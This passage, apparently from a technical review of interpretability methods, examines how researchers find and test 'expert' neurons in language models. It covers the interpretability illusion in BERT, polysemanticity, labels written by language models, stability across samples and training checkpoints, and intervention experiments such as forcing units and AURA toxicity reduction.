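| Ten random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 5.05 |

The samples are small, but a standard formula gives 95 percent intervals of about 61 to 91 percent for neurons and 6 to 31 percent for random sentences, so the gap is real. Neurons and random directions give similar results, so a pattern among a neuron's top sentences is weak evidence that the neuron is a meaningful unit. An arbitrary mixture of neurons would probably show a pattern too.

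Bolukbasi and colleagues also counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. It is less clear how many neurons that average covers. They refer to 25 neurons, but their counts for the separate datasets add up to 25, which suggests that they read 25 lists of sentences and studied fewer than 25 neurons on all four datasets.

They trace the illusion to three causes. The first is that each dataset covers a narrow slice of English, and a simple classifier given BERT's values could tell the four apart with high accuracy. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours with a shared topic. Unusual sentences add to this effect. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten of 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1 percent of Quora sentences filled 48 percent of all top-ten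 places. But the illusion remained when they left out the most unusual 10 percent. The third cause is the annotators, who reported averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

Some of BERT's neurons do track something across all four kinds of text, but the top ten sentences are a poor way to find out what. Bolukbasi and colleagues also divided each dataset into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In any one dataset, this held for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9 percent of pairs, but that is still far more than chance would give across all four.

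If a search covers only one corpus, the name given to a neuron may hold only for that kind of text. Someone who searched only Wikipedia could identify neuron 221 as an expert for historical events, and held-out Wikipedia sentences would probably confirm it. Similarly, if the invented bird neuron's corpus had no legal text, its top 20 sentences would all be about birds. A careful claim would specify the corpus, as in "separates bird sentences from others in encyclopedia articles".

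The results may not carry over fully to feed-forward hidden neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one model, one token position and mainly one layer, and looked only informally at two earlier layers. Each hidden neuron passes through its own nonlinearity, which favors concepts lining up with single neurons rather than with random mixtures of neurons. The problem may still occur there, so the experiment is worth repeating on hidden neurons, with random directions as the control.

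### Neurons with several meanings

The invented bird neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts. One common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons also arise without superposition, when features have perfectly separate directions that don't line up with the neurons. Finding a polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't show that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

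Mixed neurons, which respond to more than one concept, can be hard to recognise. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) re-examined a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL that an earlier project had labelled "possibly monosemantic", meaning it might respond to just one concept. The text that strongly activated it included numbers and time periods, personal experiences, and indefinite articles. A good score for a single description doesn't rule out a mixed neuron. *DUNE* (2026), which splits neurons into more specific subunits, gives examples of three mixed neurons in a Gemma model whose descriptions scored 0.93, 0.79 and 0.64. The neuron with the 0.93 score responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose.

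Neuron search doesn't penalise this kind of mixture unless the negative set includes sentences with the other meaning. The invented neuron would be an expert for both "bird" and "law", and each search would look successful. Comparing its scores across unrelated concepts would show the mixture.

### Wider samples and harder sentences

The most direct remedy for the illusion is to use several corpora that differ in topic and style. It helps to sort each one separately, because pooling them can hide a pattern, and to keep the raw activations. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of datasets, the ranges of a neuron's top ten activations overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the remaining cases, all ten top sentences from one dataset activated the neuron more than any of the ten from the other. A researcher who had only two top-20 lists, without the raw values, could not see that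 the bird neuron reaches 8 on court judgments and only 3 on nature writing.

Reading further down the list can also help, depending on how far one reads. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* takes 1,000 excerpts spread through the top 1 percent of a neuron's average activations and groups them into five clusters by meaning. A language model then names each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. This can reveal several meanings that a short list would miss. But in the invented corpus, the top 1 percent is 1,000 sentences of legal text, so all five names would be about law.

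A researcher can instead sample from the whole range of activations, in bands of equal width. Ten sentences with activations between 2 and 4 would all be about birds, and ten between 7 and 9 would all be legal text. Bands with equal numbers of sentences work less well, because 7,000 of the 10,000 sentences in the top tenth have activations near zero. To estimate what share of the neuron's activity the concept explains, the researcher should also read a random sample of all the sentences on which the neuron is active.

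Near-miss sentences test where a concept ends. For a bird neuron, they might describe a bat leaving a cave, a plane landing, a pillow full of feathers, or a crane lifting a steel beam. High activations on the bat and the plane suggest that the neuron responds to flight, while one on the pillow suggests that it responds to feathers. Sentences like these are rare in an ordinary corpus, so a person or a language model usually has to write them.

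*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates a similar test. A language model receives a description of a neuron and ten excerpts, five that strongly activated that neuron and five that strongly activated other neurons, and has to pick the five that match the description. Guessing would get half of them right on average. This is harder than telling the neuron's excerpts from random text, but the other excerpts will closely resemble them only if they happen to come from similar neurons.

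In a GPT-type model, words after the active token can't have caused the activation. *ADAG* (2026) includes this warning in its instructions to the language model that writes descriptions, and people need it too. The reader should preferably not know that the search was for birds, and should get some random sets mixed in, as Bolukbasi's annotators did.

### Descriptions written by language models

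Reading the sentences by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use language models to do it. *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models* (Mondal, Garodia and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It recorded the activations of 9,216 neurons of BERT base at the classification token on 86,948 Amazon reviews. Two language models proposed short descriptors for the reviews, and the researchers grouped these into about two dozen, such as "Color" and "Sound". A language model then labeled each review with the descriptors that applied to it. A neuron received the descriptors that were common among the 1 percent of reviews that activated it most.

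With two descriptors per neuron, 75 percent of the descriptors were correct, and they included half of all the correct ones. When Mondal and colleagues repeated the procedure on each half of the reviews, the two sets of results had a Jaccard similarity of 95 percent. This rules out much of the sampling noise, but not the illusion, because both halves contain only product reviews. A neuron labeled "Sound" from Amazon reviews could respond to something unrelated in a novel.

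*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, traces most current methods to a different source, a 2023 project in which Bills and colleagues set out to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL. In their method, a language model reads only a neuron's description and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of some text. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. This score depends heavily on the choice of text, and Oikarinen and colleagues found that combining top-activating text with random text failed their tests. With the invented neuron, "legal text" would score very well on such a mixture, because ten random sentences have only about a 10 percent chance of including one about birds.

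*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* tests a description by comparing the neuron's activation on newly generated text about the described concept with its activation on control text. For GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, and the average over all five was 0.65. When the researchers gave neurons descriptions written for other neurons, these figures fell to 0.65 and 0.52. Picking the best of five raises the score even for wrong descriptions, so the right baseline for the 0.85 is the mismatched score of 0.65, not the chance level of 0.5. The average of 0.65 for neurons' own descriptions suggests that many of them fit only loosely.

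Some tests favour broad descriptions. In the direct comparison used by *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a language model sees one strongly activating text and two descriptions, and chooses the more accurate description. The model is told to accept a description if at least one of its themes fits, and not to penalise the others. This suits polysemantic neurons, but a description could also be chosen more often because it lists themes the neuron doesn't respond to. A second test could catch this by measuring the neuron's activation on text about each listed theme.

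Testing labels on held-out text catches many that fit the top examples too closely. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) gives examples, though its labels describe whole sub-networks of mixture-of-experts models instead of single neurons. For one sub-network, 11 of the 20 examples contained "i.e.", and the language model labelled it as responding to common abbreviations. The label did not cover the other examples, which included word beginnings and file paths. On new text, the sub-network was active on every excerpt picked out using the label, but these made up only 30 percent of the excerpts on which it was active. A person reading the top 20 could easily have made the same mistake.

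### Mixture-of-experts models

If polysemantic neurons are the main obstacle, it matters whether some model designs have fewer of them. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) reported that mixture-of-experts models are more monosemantic than ordinary ones. Herbst and colleagues tested this on twelve trained language models, six of each kind. Their 58 concepts included parts of speech, elements of mathematical typesetting and computer code, and surface features such as capital letters.

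For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive. They ranked neurons by the absolute mean difference and trained a simple classifier on the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 neurons. They did this in every layer, and in every sub-network of the mixture-of-experts models, using only the tokens routed to that sub-network. A concept's score was the best F1 on held-out tokens anywhere in the model. If the classifier does as well with one neuron as with 64, the model has a neuron that marks the concept on its own.

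The mixture-of-experts models did better, and the gap was largest with one neuron, where they often had nearly perfect scores. (The paper only plots these scores.) Size doesn't seem to explain the result. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, beat the ordinary OLMo-7B, which uses all of them. Models that send each token to a smaller share of their sub-networks also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8.

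The comparison may favour the mixture-of-experts models because it uses the best score, and they have many more sub-networks to choose from. OLMoE has 1,024 (64 in each of 16 layers), against 32 in OLMo-7B. Its scores are also noisier, because a typical sub-network receives one-eighth of the tokens, which leaves about 156 for the held-out test instead of 1,250. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

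Filtering by the router can also change the balance of positives and negatives. Labelling every token positive gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the tokens are positive, but 0.95 when 90 percent are. Unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens after filtering, some high scores may be due more to the router's selection of tokens than to the neuron's activations.

In any neuron search, a neuron with a high score for one meaning may also have others. The invented bird neuron would pass a one-neuron test for "bird" even though it responds more strongly to legal text. But routing could reduce the number of meanings. If the router never sends legal text to the bird neuron's sub-network, the neuron can't activate on that text, and its top sentences in the whole corpus will be about birds.

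## Whether the same neurons turn up again

A list of expert neurons for "bird" depends on the sentences, the score and the version of the model that a researcher used. If new bird sentences produce a completely different list, the original list was probably an accident of its data. Researchers have tested whether such lists stay similar with new sentences, other ranking methods, other languages and further training, and found that the lists change much more in some of these cases than in others.

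### New sentences from the same source

Fedzechkina and colleagues tested whether the same neurons turn up again before they compared models with human judgements. For each concept in 50 word pairs, they had language models generate a pool of 7,000 sentences, then searched GPT-2 for expert neurons. Each search used 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 positive sentences and 1,000 or 2,000 negative ones. They ran every combination eight times, with a new random sample of sentences each time, and compared the results for sentences generated by GPT-4, Mistral 7B Instruct and an in-house chat model.

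The lists from different draws had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.8, which means that two lists of 100 neurons would have about 89 in common. Two random draws of 400 sentences from a pool of 7,000 share only about 23 sentences on average, so reused sentences can't explain the agreement. Larger positive sets gave more stable lists, but the gain was small beyond 300 sentences, and 400 did about as well as 500.

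Larger negative sets made the lists less stable at high AP thresholds. Fedzechkina and colleagues suggest this is because larger sets are more likely to include sentences related to the concept, such as a sentence about cats that also mentions dogs. They suggest the extra sentences may also activate more neurons with several meanings.

The share of positives may matter too. A neuron that is active on all 400 positives and on 3 percent of the negatives has an AP of roughly 0.93 with 1,000 negatives but 0.87 with 2,000, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps it only in the first case. Lists therefore get shorter as negatives are added, and in a shorter list each neuron near the threshold has more influence on the overlap.

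GPT-4 wrote the most varied text, with a ratio of distinct words to total words of 0.34, compared with 0.18 for Mistral, and the neuron lists from its sentences overlapped slightly more. This is slight evidence against the concern that repetitive machine-written sentences might make the lists look more stable than they are. The difference in overlap was too small to justify GPT-4's cost, so the main experiments used Mistral.

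A bigger limitation is that the test only compares sets of sentences Mistral generated from the same two prompts, one for stories and one for facts. If Mistral's bird sentences all have a storybook tone, a neuron for that tone could appear in all eight lists. A harder test would compare a list from GPT-4's sentences with one from Mistral's or from a newspaper. BERT's neuron 221 had a different theme in each corpus, which is a reason to expect less agreement in that test.

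The abstract of the final version, *ExpertLens*, describes the method's representations as stable across models and datasets. Across models, this can only mean that the relations between concepts are similar, not that the same neurons turn up, because neuron 500 in one model has no counterpart in another.

### Other ways of ranking

Fan and colleagues compared six ways of ranking neurons for a concept. The mean difference and the overlap score (IoU) use activations directly. Lasso, ridge and elastic net each train a linear classifier on a whole layer and rank neurons by their weights. Lasso pushes most weights to zero, leaving a few neurons, ridge spreads the weight over groups of correlated neurons, and elastic net combines the two. The remaining method fits a Gaussian distribution to the activations and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves prediction.

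Researchers often judge a ranking by training a new classifier on its top neurons and measuring accuracy. Fan and colleagues show that this is a poor test, because the new classifier can learn the task from almost any 100 neurons, and the test is biased towards rankings that came from a similar classifier. For parts of speech in BERT, 100 neurons picked at random gave an accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.96 for the top 100 by mean difference and 0.98 for the top 100 by ridge.

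Fan and colleagues instead scored each method by its agreement with the others, using two measures. AvgOverlap is the average Jaccard similarity between one method's top neurons and those of every other method. NeuronVote merges all the methods' rankings into one list, giving a neuron more points the higher each method ranks it. It then measures how much a method's top neurons overlap with the top of the merged list. The table gives both measures for parts of speech in BERT, averaged over the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons in layers 1, 6 and 12.

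| Method | AvgOverlap | NeuronVote |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | **0.269** | **0.532** |
| Elastic net | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| Lasso | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| Ridge | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Overlap score (IoU) | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The mean difference also did well in two other models, RoBERTa and the multilingual XLM-R. It had the highest NeuronVote score in eight of nine combinations of model and layer for parts of speech, and in six of nine for semantic tags. In BERT, its score fell from 0.550 at layer 6 to 0.515 at layer 12, the last layer, while elastic net's fell from 0.544 to 0.391.

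Only the most similar ranking methods share more than 60 percent of their top neurons, although the paper's abstract gives that figure for ranking methods in general. The mean difference and elastic net, for example, shared up to 66 percent. The mean difference and the overlap score shared at most 30 percent, even though both use only activations, so switching from one to the other would replace most of the list.

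Winning the vote also doesn't make a method right. Three of the six methods are versions of the same classifier, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could skew the result. All six use the same words and labels, so every method could select a neuron that detects only one very common word.

Fan and colleagues also tried dividing the mean difference by the neuron's range on the concept's words, a score they call MeanSelect. Like dividing by the spread within both sets, this limits the effect of a single very large activation. But in all nine combinations for parts of speech, MeanSelect had a lower NeuronVote score than the plain mean difference. The comparison did not include average precision, so it doesn't show how well lists ranked by it would agree with the others.

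Gurnee and colleagues took another approach in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), restricting each classifier to $k$ neurons. At $k=1$, the classifier can only threshold a single neuron, which is very close to neuron search. In seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they found middle-layer neurons that seemed dedicated to broad features of the context, while early layers represented many features through combinations of neurons. This study and the comparison by Fan and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest because the models they cover are much smaller than those in use in 2026.

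### The same concept in another language

Translating the sentences changes the keyword, which redrawing them does not, so it can help show whether a neuron responds to the word or to its meaning. A neuron that only detects the token "bird" should have a low AP on Spanish sentences about a "pájaro". A neuron with a high AP in both languages is more likely to respond to the meaning, unless the word is spelled the same in both, like "hospital".

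In *Cross-lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025), Riemenschneider and Frank compared neurons' expert scores for the same concept in different languages and tracked the correlation as multilingual models trained. The models first formed representations specific to each language, which gradually converged. Some neurons became increasingly reliable predictors of one concept in several languages.

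A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the top neurons are the same. It covers the whole range of scores, so the many neurons with middling scores could produce it even if the top 50 in English and the top 50 in Spanish shared few neurons. Comparing the two lists would show how much they overlap.

### Calibrated concept profiles

An overlap of 0.8 is hard to judge without knowing how much a list changes through noise alone. Wilam addresses this with the calibrated concept profile, which measures the noise as part of the search. The method comes from a single-author preprint on one model, OpenCoder-1.5B, which has 147,456 feed-forward hidden neurons. The concepts are 169 elements of Python, such as the "for" loop and the function `len`. A program generates three sets of prompts:

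- Set A contains the element in its normal role, such as `for x in range(n):` followed by the body of a loop.
- Set B contains the same token in a comment, a string or a name, or in another grammatical role.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without a target.

The program chooses names, nesting, length and nearby statements at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. It measures each neuron's activation at the element's first token. The neuron's score is the mean difference in activation between sets A and B, divided by the spread of its activation on set C. Subtracting the activation on set B removes the response to the token itself. Wilam calls the 5 percent of neurons with the highest scores, 7,373 in all, the element's carriers.

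How much a neuron's activation normally varies depends on where it is read, so Wilam measures this variation separately for 20 kinds of position. Each kind pairs one of four classes of token, such as keywords or identifiers, with one of five bands of the prompt's length.

Wilam measures noise by generating the prompts twice, with new names and surroundings, and comparing the results. But both draws use the same eight basic forms of each element. Two researchers who chose their own forms would probably get results that differ more, so this measure likely understates the noise.

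Wilam uses the scores only after two checks succeed. One shuffles the labels of sets A and B, and the other splits a single set in half and treats the halves as A and B. Both should produce only small profiles, and the real profile has to be larger than the 95th percentile of these artificial ones. For the 31 elements tested, the real profile was typically 10.7 times that percentile with shuffled labels and 12.8 times with split halves, and never less than about 6 times.

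These checks apply to the profile as a whole, not to each neuron in it. The 5 percent rule selects 7,373 carriers for every element, regardless of how many neurons actually respond to it. Wilam also ran the search on a copy of the model with random weights. In that copy, the two draws shared 28 percent of their carriers, compared with 84 percent in the trained model and 5 percent expected by chance. Lists of carriers can therefore overlap several times more than expected by chance even in an untrained model.

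### How much the list changes

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed the same elements through training, from 4.19 billion to 2.03 trillion tokens. The table shows results from both preprints.

| Comparison | Share of carriers in common |
|---|---|
| Prompts with new names and surroundings | 0.84 |
| A coarser measure of ordinary spread | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| Indented "for" and unindented "for" | 0.49 |
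| "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Late in training, 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart | about 0.54 |
| 84 billion tokens and 2.03 trillion tokens | 0.14 |
| Two random lists | 0.05 |

These figures are shares of a list, not Jaccard similarities. For lists of equal length, the Jaccard similarity of 0.8 that Fedzechkina and colleagues found is equivalent to a share of 0.89.

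Changing only the unit can change which neurons are listed. Switching to a coarser measure of spread, such as one that ignores the token's position in the prompt, changed the list more than drawing a new set of prompts did for between 78 and 167 of the 169 elements, depending on the measure. Two researchers with identical activations could therefore name noticeably different neurons because they defined ordinary behaviour differently.

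The mix of prompts affects the profile even more than the particular draw does. When Wilam changed the proportions of features such as nesting and surrounding code, the profile typically moved 2.3 times as far as it did between two draws. Adding prompts of the same kind would help little, since 56 of the 720 in each set were typically enough to reproduce the full profile almost exactly. The same may be true of sentences about birds. If random draws give lists of neurons that overlap heavily, there are enough sentences, but a different kind of text could still give a different list.

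The two rows about "for" show that the carriers depend on both the token and its role. OpenCoder uses different tokens for an indented and an unindented "for", and the two share about half of their carriers even though both start a loop. In a comprehension, Python's compact way of building a list, "for" has a different role, and the overlap is only about a quarter. This dependence on both token and role fits the earlier evidence that many apparent concept neurons partly detect keywords.

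### The list keeps changing during training

Wilam also measured how well the model predicted tokens that the grammar requires, such as the colon after `for x in y`, for the 16 elements where this was possible. These predictions mostly stopped improving after the first 4 percent of the training covered by the study, but the carriers kept changing for all 169 elements. The change slowed but never fell to the level of noise. Near the end, checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart still differed by about 30 percentage points more than two draws at the same checkpoint.

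The 5 percent cut-off does not seem to cause this. About a third of the change came from neurons that crossed the cut-off by a small margin, but no list settled at stricter cut-offs either, and the scores of all neurons together showed the same slow drift. To test whether the analysis could detect settling, Wilam added artificial cases to the data. The analysis detected more than 99 percent of the abrupt cases but none of the gradual ones that began at 1 trillion tokens or later, so some lists might have been settling slowly near the end.

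Neurons that leave a list often come back. After 57 percent of departures, the neuron returned at a later checkpoint, compared with 17 percent for similar neurons that were also off the list at the time. But no earlier list came back as a whole. Wilam thinks the best explanation is that many different sets of neurons can do the same job, and training keeps moving the model among them. The experiment can't confirm this, because it covers only one training run.

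An old list of carriers also becomes a poorer guide to which neurons the model uses. At the end of training, removing the current carriers raised the prediction loss at the required tokens by 0.40 nats (a unit of prediction loss) more than removing random neurons did. Removing the carriers found earlier, at 84 billion tokens, raised it by only 0.14 nats more than removing random neurons, and the interval around that figure included zero.

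Other studies that Wilam cites report differing results. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the top 1 percent of neurons for particular facts in OLMo-7B overlapped by at most 10.2 percent between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart. Nandan and colleagues (2025) found that more than 80 percent of "universal" neurons, which behave alike in separately trained copies of GPT-2 Small, persisted between steps 100,000 and 300,000. Universal neurons may be unusually stable, and neither result is directly comparable with a list of 7,373 carriers.

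Relations between concepts may be more stable than the neurons. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that the overlap between two concepts' expert neurons correlated with human judgements at every Pythia checkpoint they tested from step 512 on. They did not check whether the experts stayed the same across checkpoints, and "cat" and "dog" could still share many experts even if most of those experts changed.

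A finished model's weights no longer change, so this drift doesn't affect a search within one released model. It matters when a researcher reuses a list of neurons after further training or on the next version of the model. Running the search again is safer and takes little compute.

### Neurons, probes and learned features

If the neurons change while the model's behaviour stays the same, single neurons may be the wrong thing to look for. Many researchers have moved to probes or sparse autoencoders, which both require training a second model on the activations. Wilam argues that reading neurons directly avoids this extra model and identifies parts of the original network that a researcher can remove. Researchers can also repeat the measurement at other checkpoints.

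Wilam's main evidence against probes is that they become too accurate to be informative. Probes trained to separate sets A and B had a median accuracy of 0.998 at the first checkpoint and 0.999 at the end, so they could not show that the carriers were changing or rank the 169 elements by how well the model represented them. But these probes used a whole layer. A probe restricted to one neuron, like those of Gurnee and colleagues, identifies a specific neuron, and its accuracy is less likely to be close to perfect.

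The probe's steady accuracy can also be seen as a point in its favour, because it shows that the information is still available when most of the neurons originally listed are no longer on the list. This result is more useful for finding out whether a model distinguishes a loop from the word "for" in a comment, while a list of neurons is more useful for changing or removing specific parts of the model.

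Unlike neuron search, sparse autoencoders can find concepts nobody thought to search for. But a standard autoencoder learns its features from one checkpoint, so matching features between checkpoints requires a crosscoder, a similar network trained on several checkpoints together. Wilam cites a 2026 study by Bayazit and colleagues in which crosscoder features consolidated during training, whereas the carriers in OpenCoder kept changing. The two studies used different models and methods, so it is still unclear whether learned features are more stable than neurons for the same concept in the same model.

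## Testing whether the model uses the neurons

To test whether a high-ranking neuron affects what the model writes, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and compare the model's output before and after.

### What activates a neuron and what it promotes

The row $k_i$ determines when a hidden neuron is active, and the output vector $v_i$ determines what it then adds. At the end of the network, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, by taking the dot product of the final vector with that token's own vector $u_w$. Leaving out normalisation and the later layers, neuron $i$ changes the logit of token $w$ by

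$$\Delta\,\text{logit}_w = a_i\,(v_i \cdot u_w)$$

Corpus search measures only the activation $a_i$. If a neuron's activation reaches 5 on bird words but $v_i \cdot u_w$ is at most 0.001 for every token, the neuron changes each logit by at most 0.005, which makes practically no difference. A neuron whose activation reaches only 2 but has a dot product of 0.5 with "nest" adds 1 to that token's logit and multiplies its odds by 2.7.

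A neuron can also act through later layers, but those layers may not respond to its output. If several neurons have the same function, changing one may have no visible effect. A neuron's output can promote something other than what activates it. For example, a neuron that is active on "robin" might promote "sang", or lower the logit of "robin" so that the model doesn't repeat the word.

In 2023, researchers studied how GPT-2 Large chooses between "a" and "an". Given a prompt about picking an apple, the model assigned "an" a 64 percent probability. When the prompt had a lemon instead, the model preferred "a". The researchers then ran the lemon prompt with one neuron's activation copied from the apple prompt. Copying neuron 892 in layer 31 restored 50 percent of the lost preference for "an", while copying the whole layer's feed-forward output restored 49 percent.

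This neuron's output vector has a higher dot product with "an" than with any other token, but the neuron is active on the token before "an". Those preceding tokens need not have anything in common, so someone reading them might see no pattern. A word-level search for "an" would look one token too late, and a sentence-level search with max pooling might find the neuron but describe it as detecting "an". Checking the token after each strong activation would reveal the pattern.

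### Silencing, averaging and forcing

Most intervention tests follow the same steps:

1. Choose a measure of the output, such as how often the model mentions birds.
2. Run the unmodified model on a set of prompts and record the measure.
3. Run the model again on the same prompts, changing the candidates' activations as it computes them and letting the later layers respond as usual.
4. Repeat the third step with control neurons and compare the results.

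The simplest change is silencing, which sets $a_i$ to zero, but zero is an unusual value for some neurons. Neuron A in the scoring example had an activation of about 5 on every sentence, so silencing it would remove about $5v_i$ from the model's computation on all text. If the model then wrote less about birds, the reason could be general damage to the model.

Mean ablation, which replaces the activation with the neuron's average on ordinary text, avoids much of this damage. Neuron A would stay at about 5, and neuron B, the good bird detector, would stay near 0.05 even on bird sentences. The later layers still get the neuron's usual contribution, but it no longer depends on whether the sentence is about birds.

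Forcing sets the neuron to the value it typically has on positive sentences, whatever the input. Suau and colleagues used the median value over those sentences in 2020 and the mean in later work. Because they pool by maximum, the mean is taken over the neuron's peaks and may be far from its value on most tokens. Neuron P from the pooling example, which reached 6.0 on a single token, would output 6.0 on every token.

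If silencing the candidate neurons stops the model from writing about birds, the model needs them for that topic. If forcing them to activate makes the model write about birds, they can push it towards the topic, but it may normally rely on other neurons.

### The controls a test needs

Changing enough neurons will alter a model's output whichever neurons they are, so the most important control is to make the same change to an equal number of random neurons. These need to come from the same layers as the candidates, because a change in an early layer passes through more of the network. They also need to have similar activations. Silencing a neuron that is already at zero does nothing, so almost any candidates would look important compared with random neurons that are rarely active.

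Forcing also requires changing the random neurons by as much as the candidates. An unrelated neuron typically has about the same value on bird sentences as on other sentences, so forcing it to that value may change it only slightly. A harder test would move each random neuron by as many of its own standard deviations as its matched candidate.

One random set is too few to compare the candidate neurons against. Even if the candidates are no better than random sets, they have a one in eleven chance of beating ten out of ten random sets, and a one in twenty chance of beating nineteen out of nineteen.

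Two more controls test whether the effect is specific to the concept. Forcing the neurons for "fish" should make the model write about fish, not birds. The model should also predict unrelated text about as well as before. Researchers usually measure this by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

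### Forcing "bird" in GPT-2 Large

Suau and colleagues tested their "bird" units by forcing them on while GPT-2 Large continued "Once upon a time". With 40 units forced on, the text was about treasures and a horse. With 60, it mentioned the invasion of house sparrows, and with 80, ancestors who rode on "chicken-like air wings". With 200 units, or 0.048 percent of the 414,720 they examined, the text became incoherent and ended by repeating the word "bird".

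They take this as proof that expert units have a causal effect on the output. The evidence is one sample continuation for each number of units. Sparrows and chicken wings are unlikely to appear by chance after that opening, so the effect is probably real. But the model picks its words partly at random, and another sample with 40 units might have included a bird. The main text doesn't include a count of how often birds appear. It also has no comparison with randomly chosen units, so it is hard to say how much of the breakdown at 200 units is specific to these neurons.

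The repetition of "bird" suggests that some of the units promote the word itself. Two other samples suggest that forcing can also induce a meaning, since neither contains the target word "lead". Forcing 50 units for "lead" in the sense of an advantage in a race produced text about starting at the front and a podium. Forcing 100 units for "lead" the metal produced text that mentioned nickel, zinc and copper.

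### Counting pronouns

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2021), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, reprinted the bird samples but described the sampling rule and the forced value differently. In a new measurement, they gave GPT-2 Medium 1,037 openings, such as "The nurse said that", made from 61 occupations and 17 templates. They forced between 0 and 300 units for "woman" or "man" and generated 100 continuations at each level. For each opening, they looked for the parity point, where "she" or "her" is as likely as "he" or "his".

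The median parity point was about 15 units for "woman" and 4 for "man". Openings that started with a stronger bias generally needed more units. With "man" forced, only 16 openings needed more than 20 units, and 15 of those were about nurses. The number of units therefore has to be chosen separately for each opening, because a single setting would leave some biased and push others too far.

At parity, they compared the quality of the text with that of two other methods, FUDGE and PPLM-BoW, using a different GPT model to measure perplexity. FUDGE adjusts the output probabilities with a separately trained model, and PPLM-BoW shifts the model's internal state towards a chosen list of words.

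| Method | Median perplexity at parity, "woman" | Median perplexity at parity, "man" |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing expert units | **69.5** | **64.6** |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM-BoW | 288.2 | 262.5 |

FUDGE and PPLM-BoW each used only one word, "woman" or "man", while the search for expert units used hundreds of sentences. A better word list might have improved their results.

Suau and colleagues used the openings "The nurse said that" and "The doctor said that" to compare the top 30 units by AP with lower-ranked groups of 30 and with ten random sets. The top 30 raised the probability of the intended pronoun most, which supports the ranking by AP. The effect mostly shrank further down the list, but it rose again for units 121 to 150 in one case and 91 to 120 in the other, so some units with only moderate AP have a real effect. The control is useful but small, since it covers only two openings,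 and the paper does not describe the random sets as matched.

Forcing worked less well for a concept without a good detector. The best unit for "work" had an AP of 0.85, compared with more than 0.99 for "smoke", "gold" and "retirement". Forcing 60 units gave mostly readable text about each of those three concepts. For "work", the sample with 40 units had no clear connection to the concept, and with 70 or more the text became incoherent. One failed concept is too few to establish a rule, but it is consistent with the idea that AP gives some indication of how well forcing will work.

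Setting the top-ranked neurons to zero did not remove a concept from the output. This may be because many other neurons also carry the concept, or because the model does not normally depend on the top-ranked ones.

### Reducing toxic output

Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, returned to the problem of removing a concept. They searched for toxicity with 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Wikipedia comments, and ranked units outside the attention blocks by AUC. They tried three interventions. The first sets the top $k$ units to zero. The second, damping, multiplies them all by the same constant. The third, AURA, multiplies each unit with an AUC above 0.5 by its own factor:

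$$\alpha_i = 2\,(1 - \text{AUC}_i)$$

AURA silences a perfect toxicity detector, halves the activation of a unit with an AUC of 0.75, and leaves a unit at chance unchanged. It has no parameters to tune. For zeroing, the researchers chose the $k$ that gave each model the best result while raising perplexity by less than 2. The models then completed each of 5,000 prompts 25 times, and a classifier scored the toxicity of the completions.

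| Model | Toxicity reduction, zeroing | Perplexity change, zeroing | Toxicity reduction, AURA | Perplexity change, AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.1× | −0.17 | **1.3×** | −0.96 |
| Falcon 7B | 1.1× | −0.01 | **2.1×** | +0.52 |
| Falcon 40B | 1.0× | −0.01 | **1.6×** | +0.24 |
| MPT 7B | 1.1× | +0.06 | **1.8×** | +0.34 |
| MPT 30B | 1.1× | +0.06 | **1.6×** | +0.26 |
| Llama 2 7B | **2.9×** | +1.94 | 1.7× | +1.98 |
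| Mistral 7B | **3.7×** | +0.54 | 2.2× | +0.72 |

Zeroing did little in the first five models but worked better than AURA in Llama 2 and Mistral, so the earlier conclusion that zeroing cannot remove a concept was too general. The difference may be due to the gated feed-forward blocks in Llama 2 and Mistral, which the other models lack, but this explanation is untested here.

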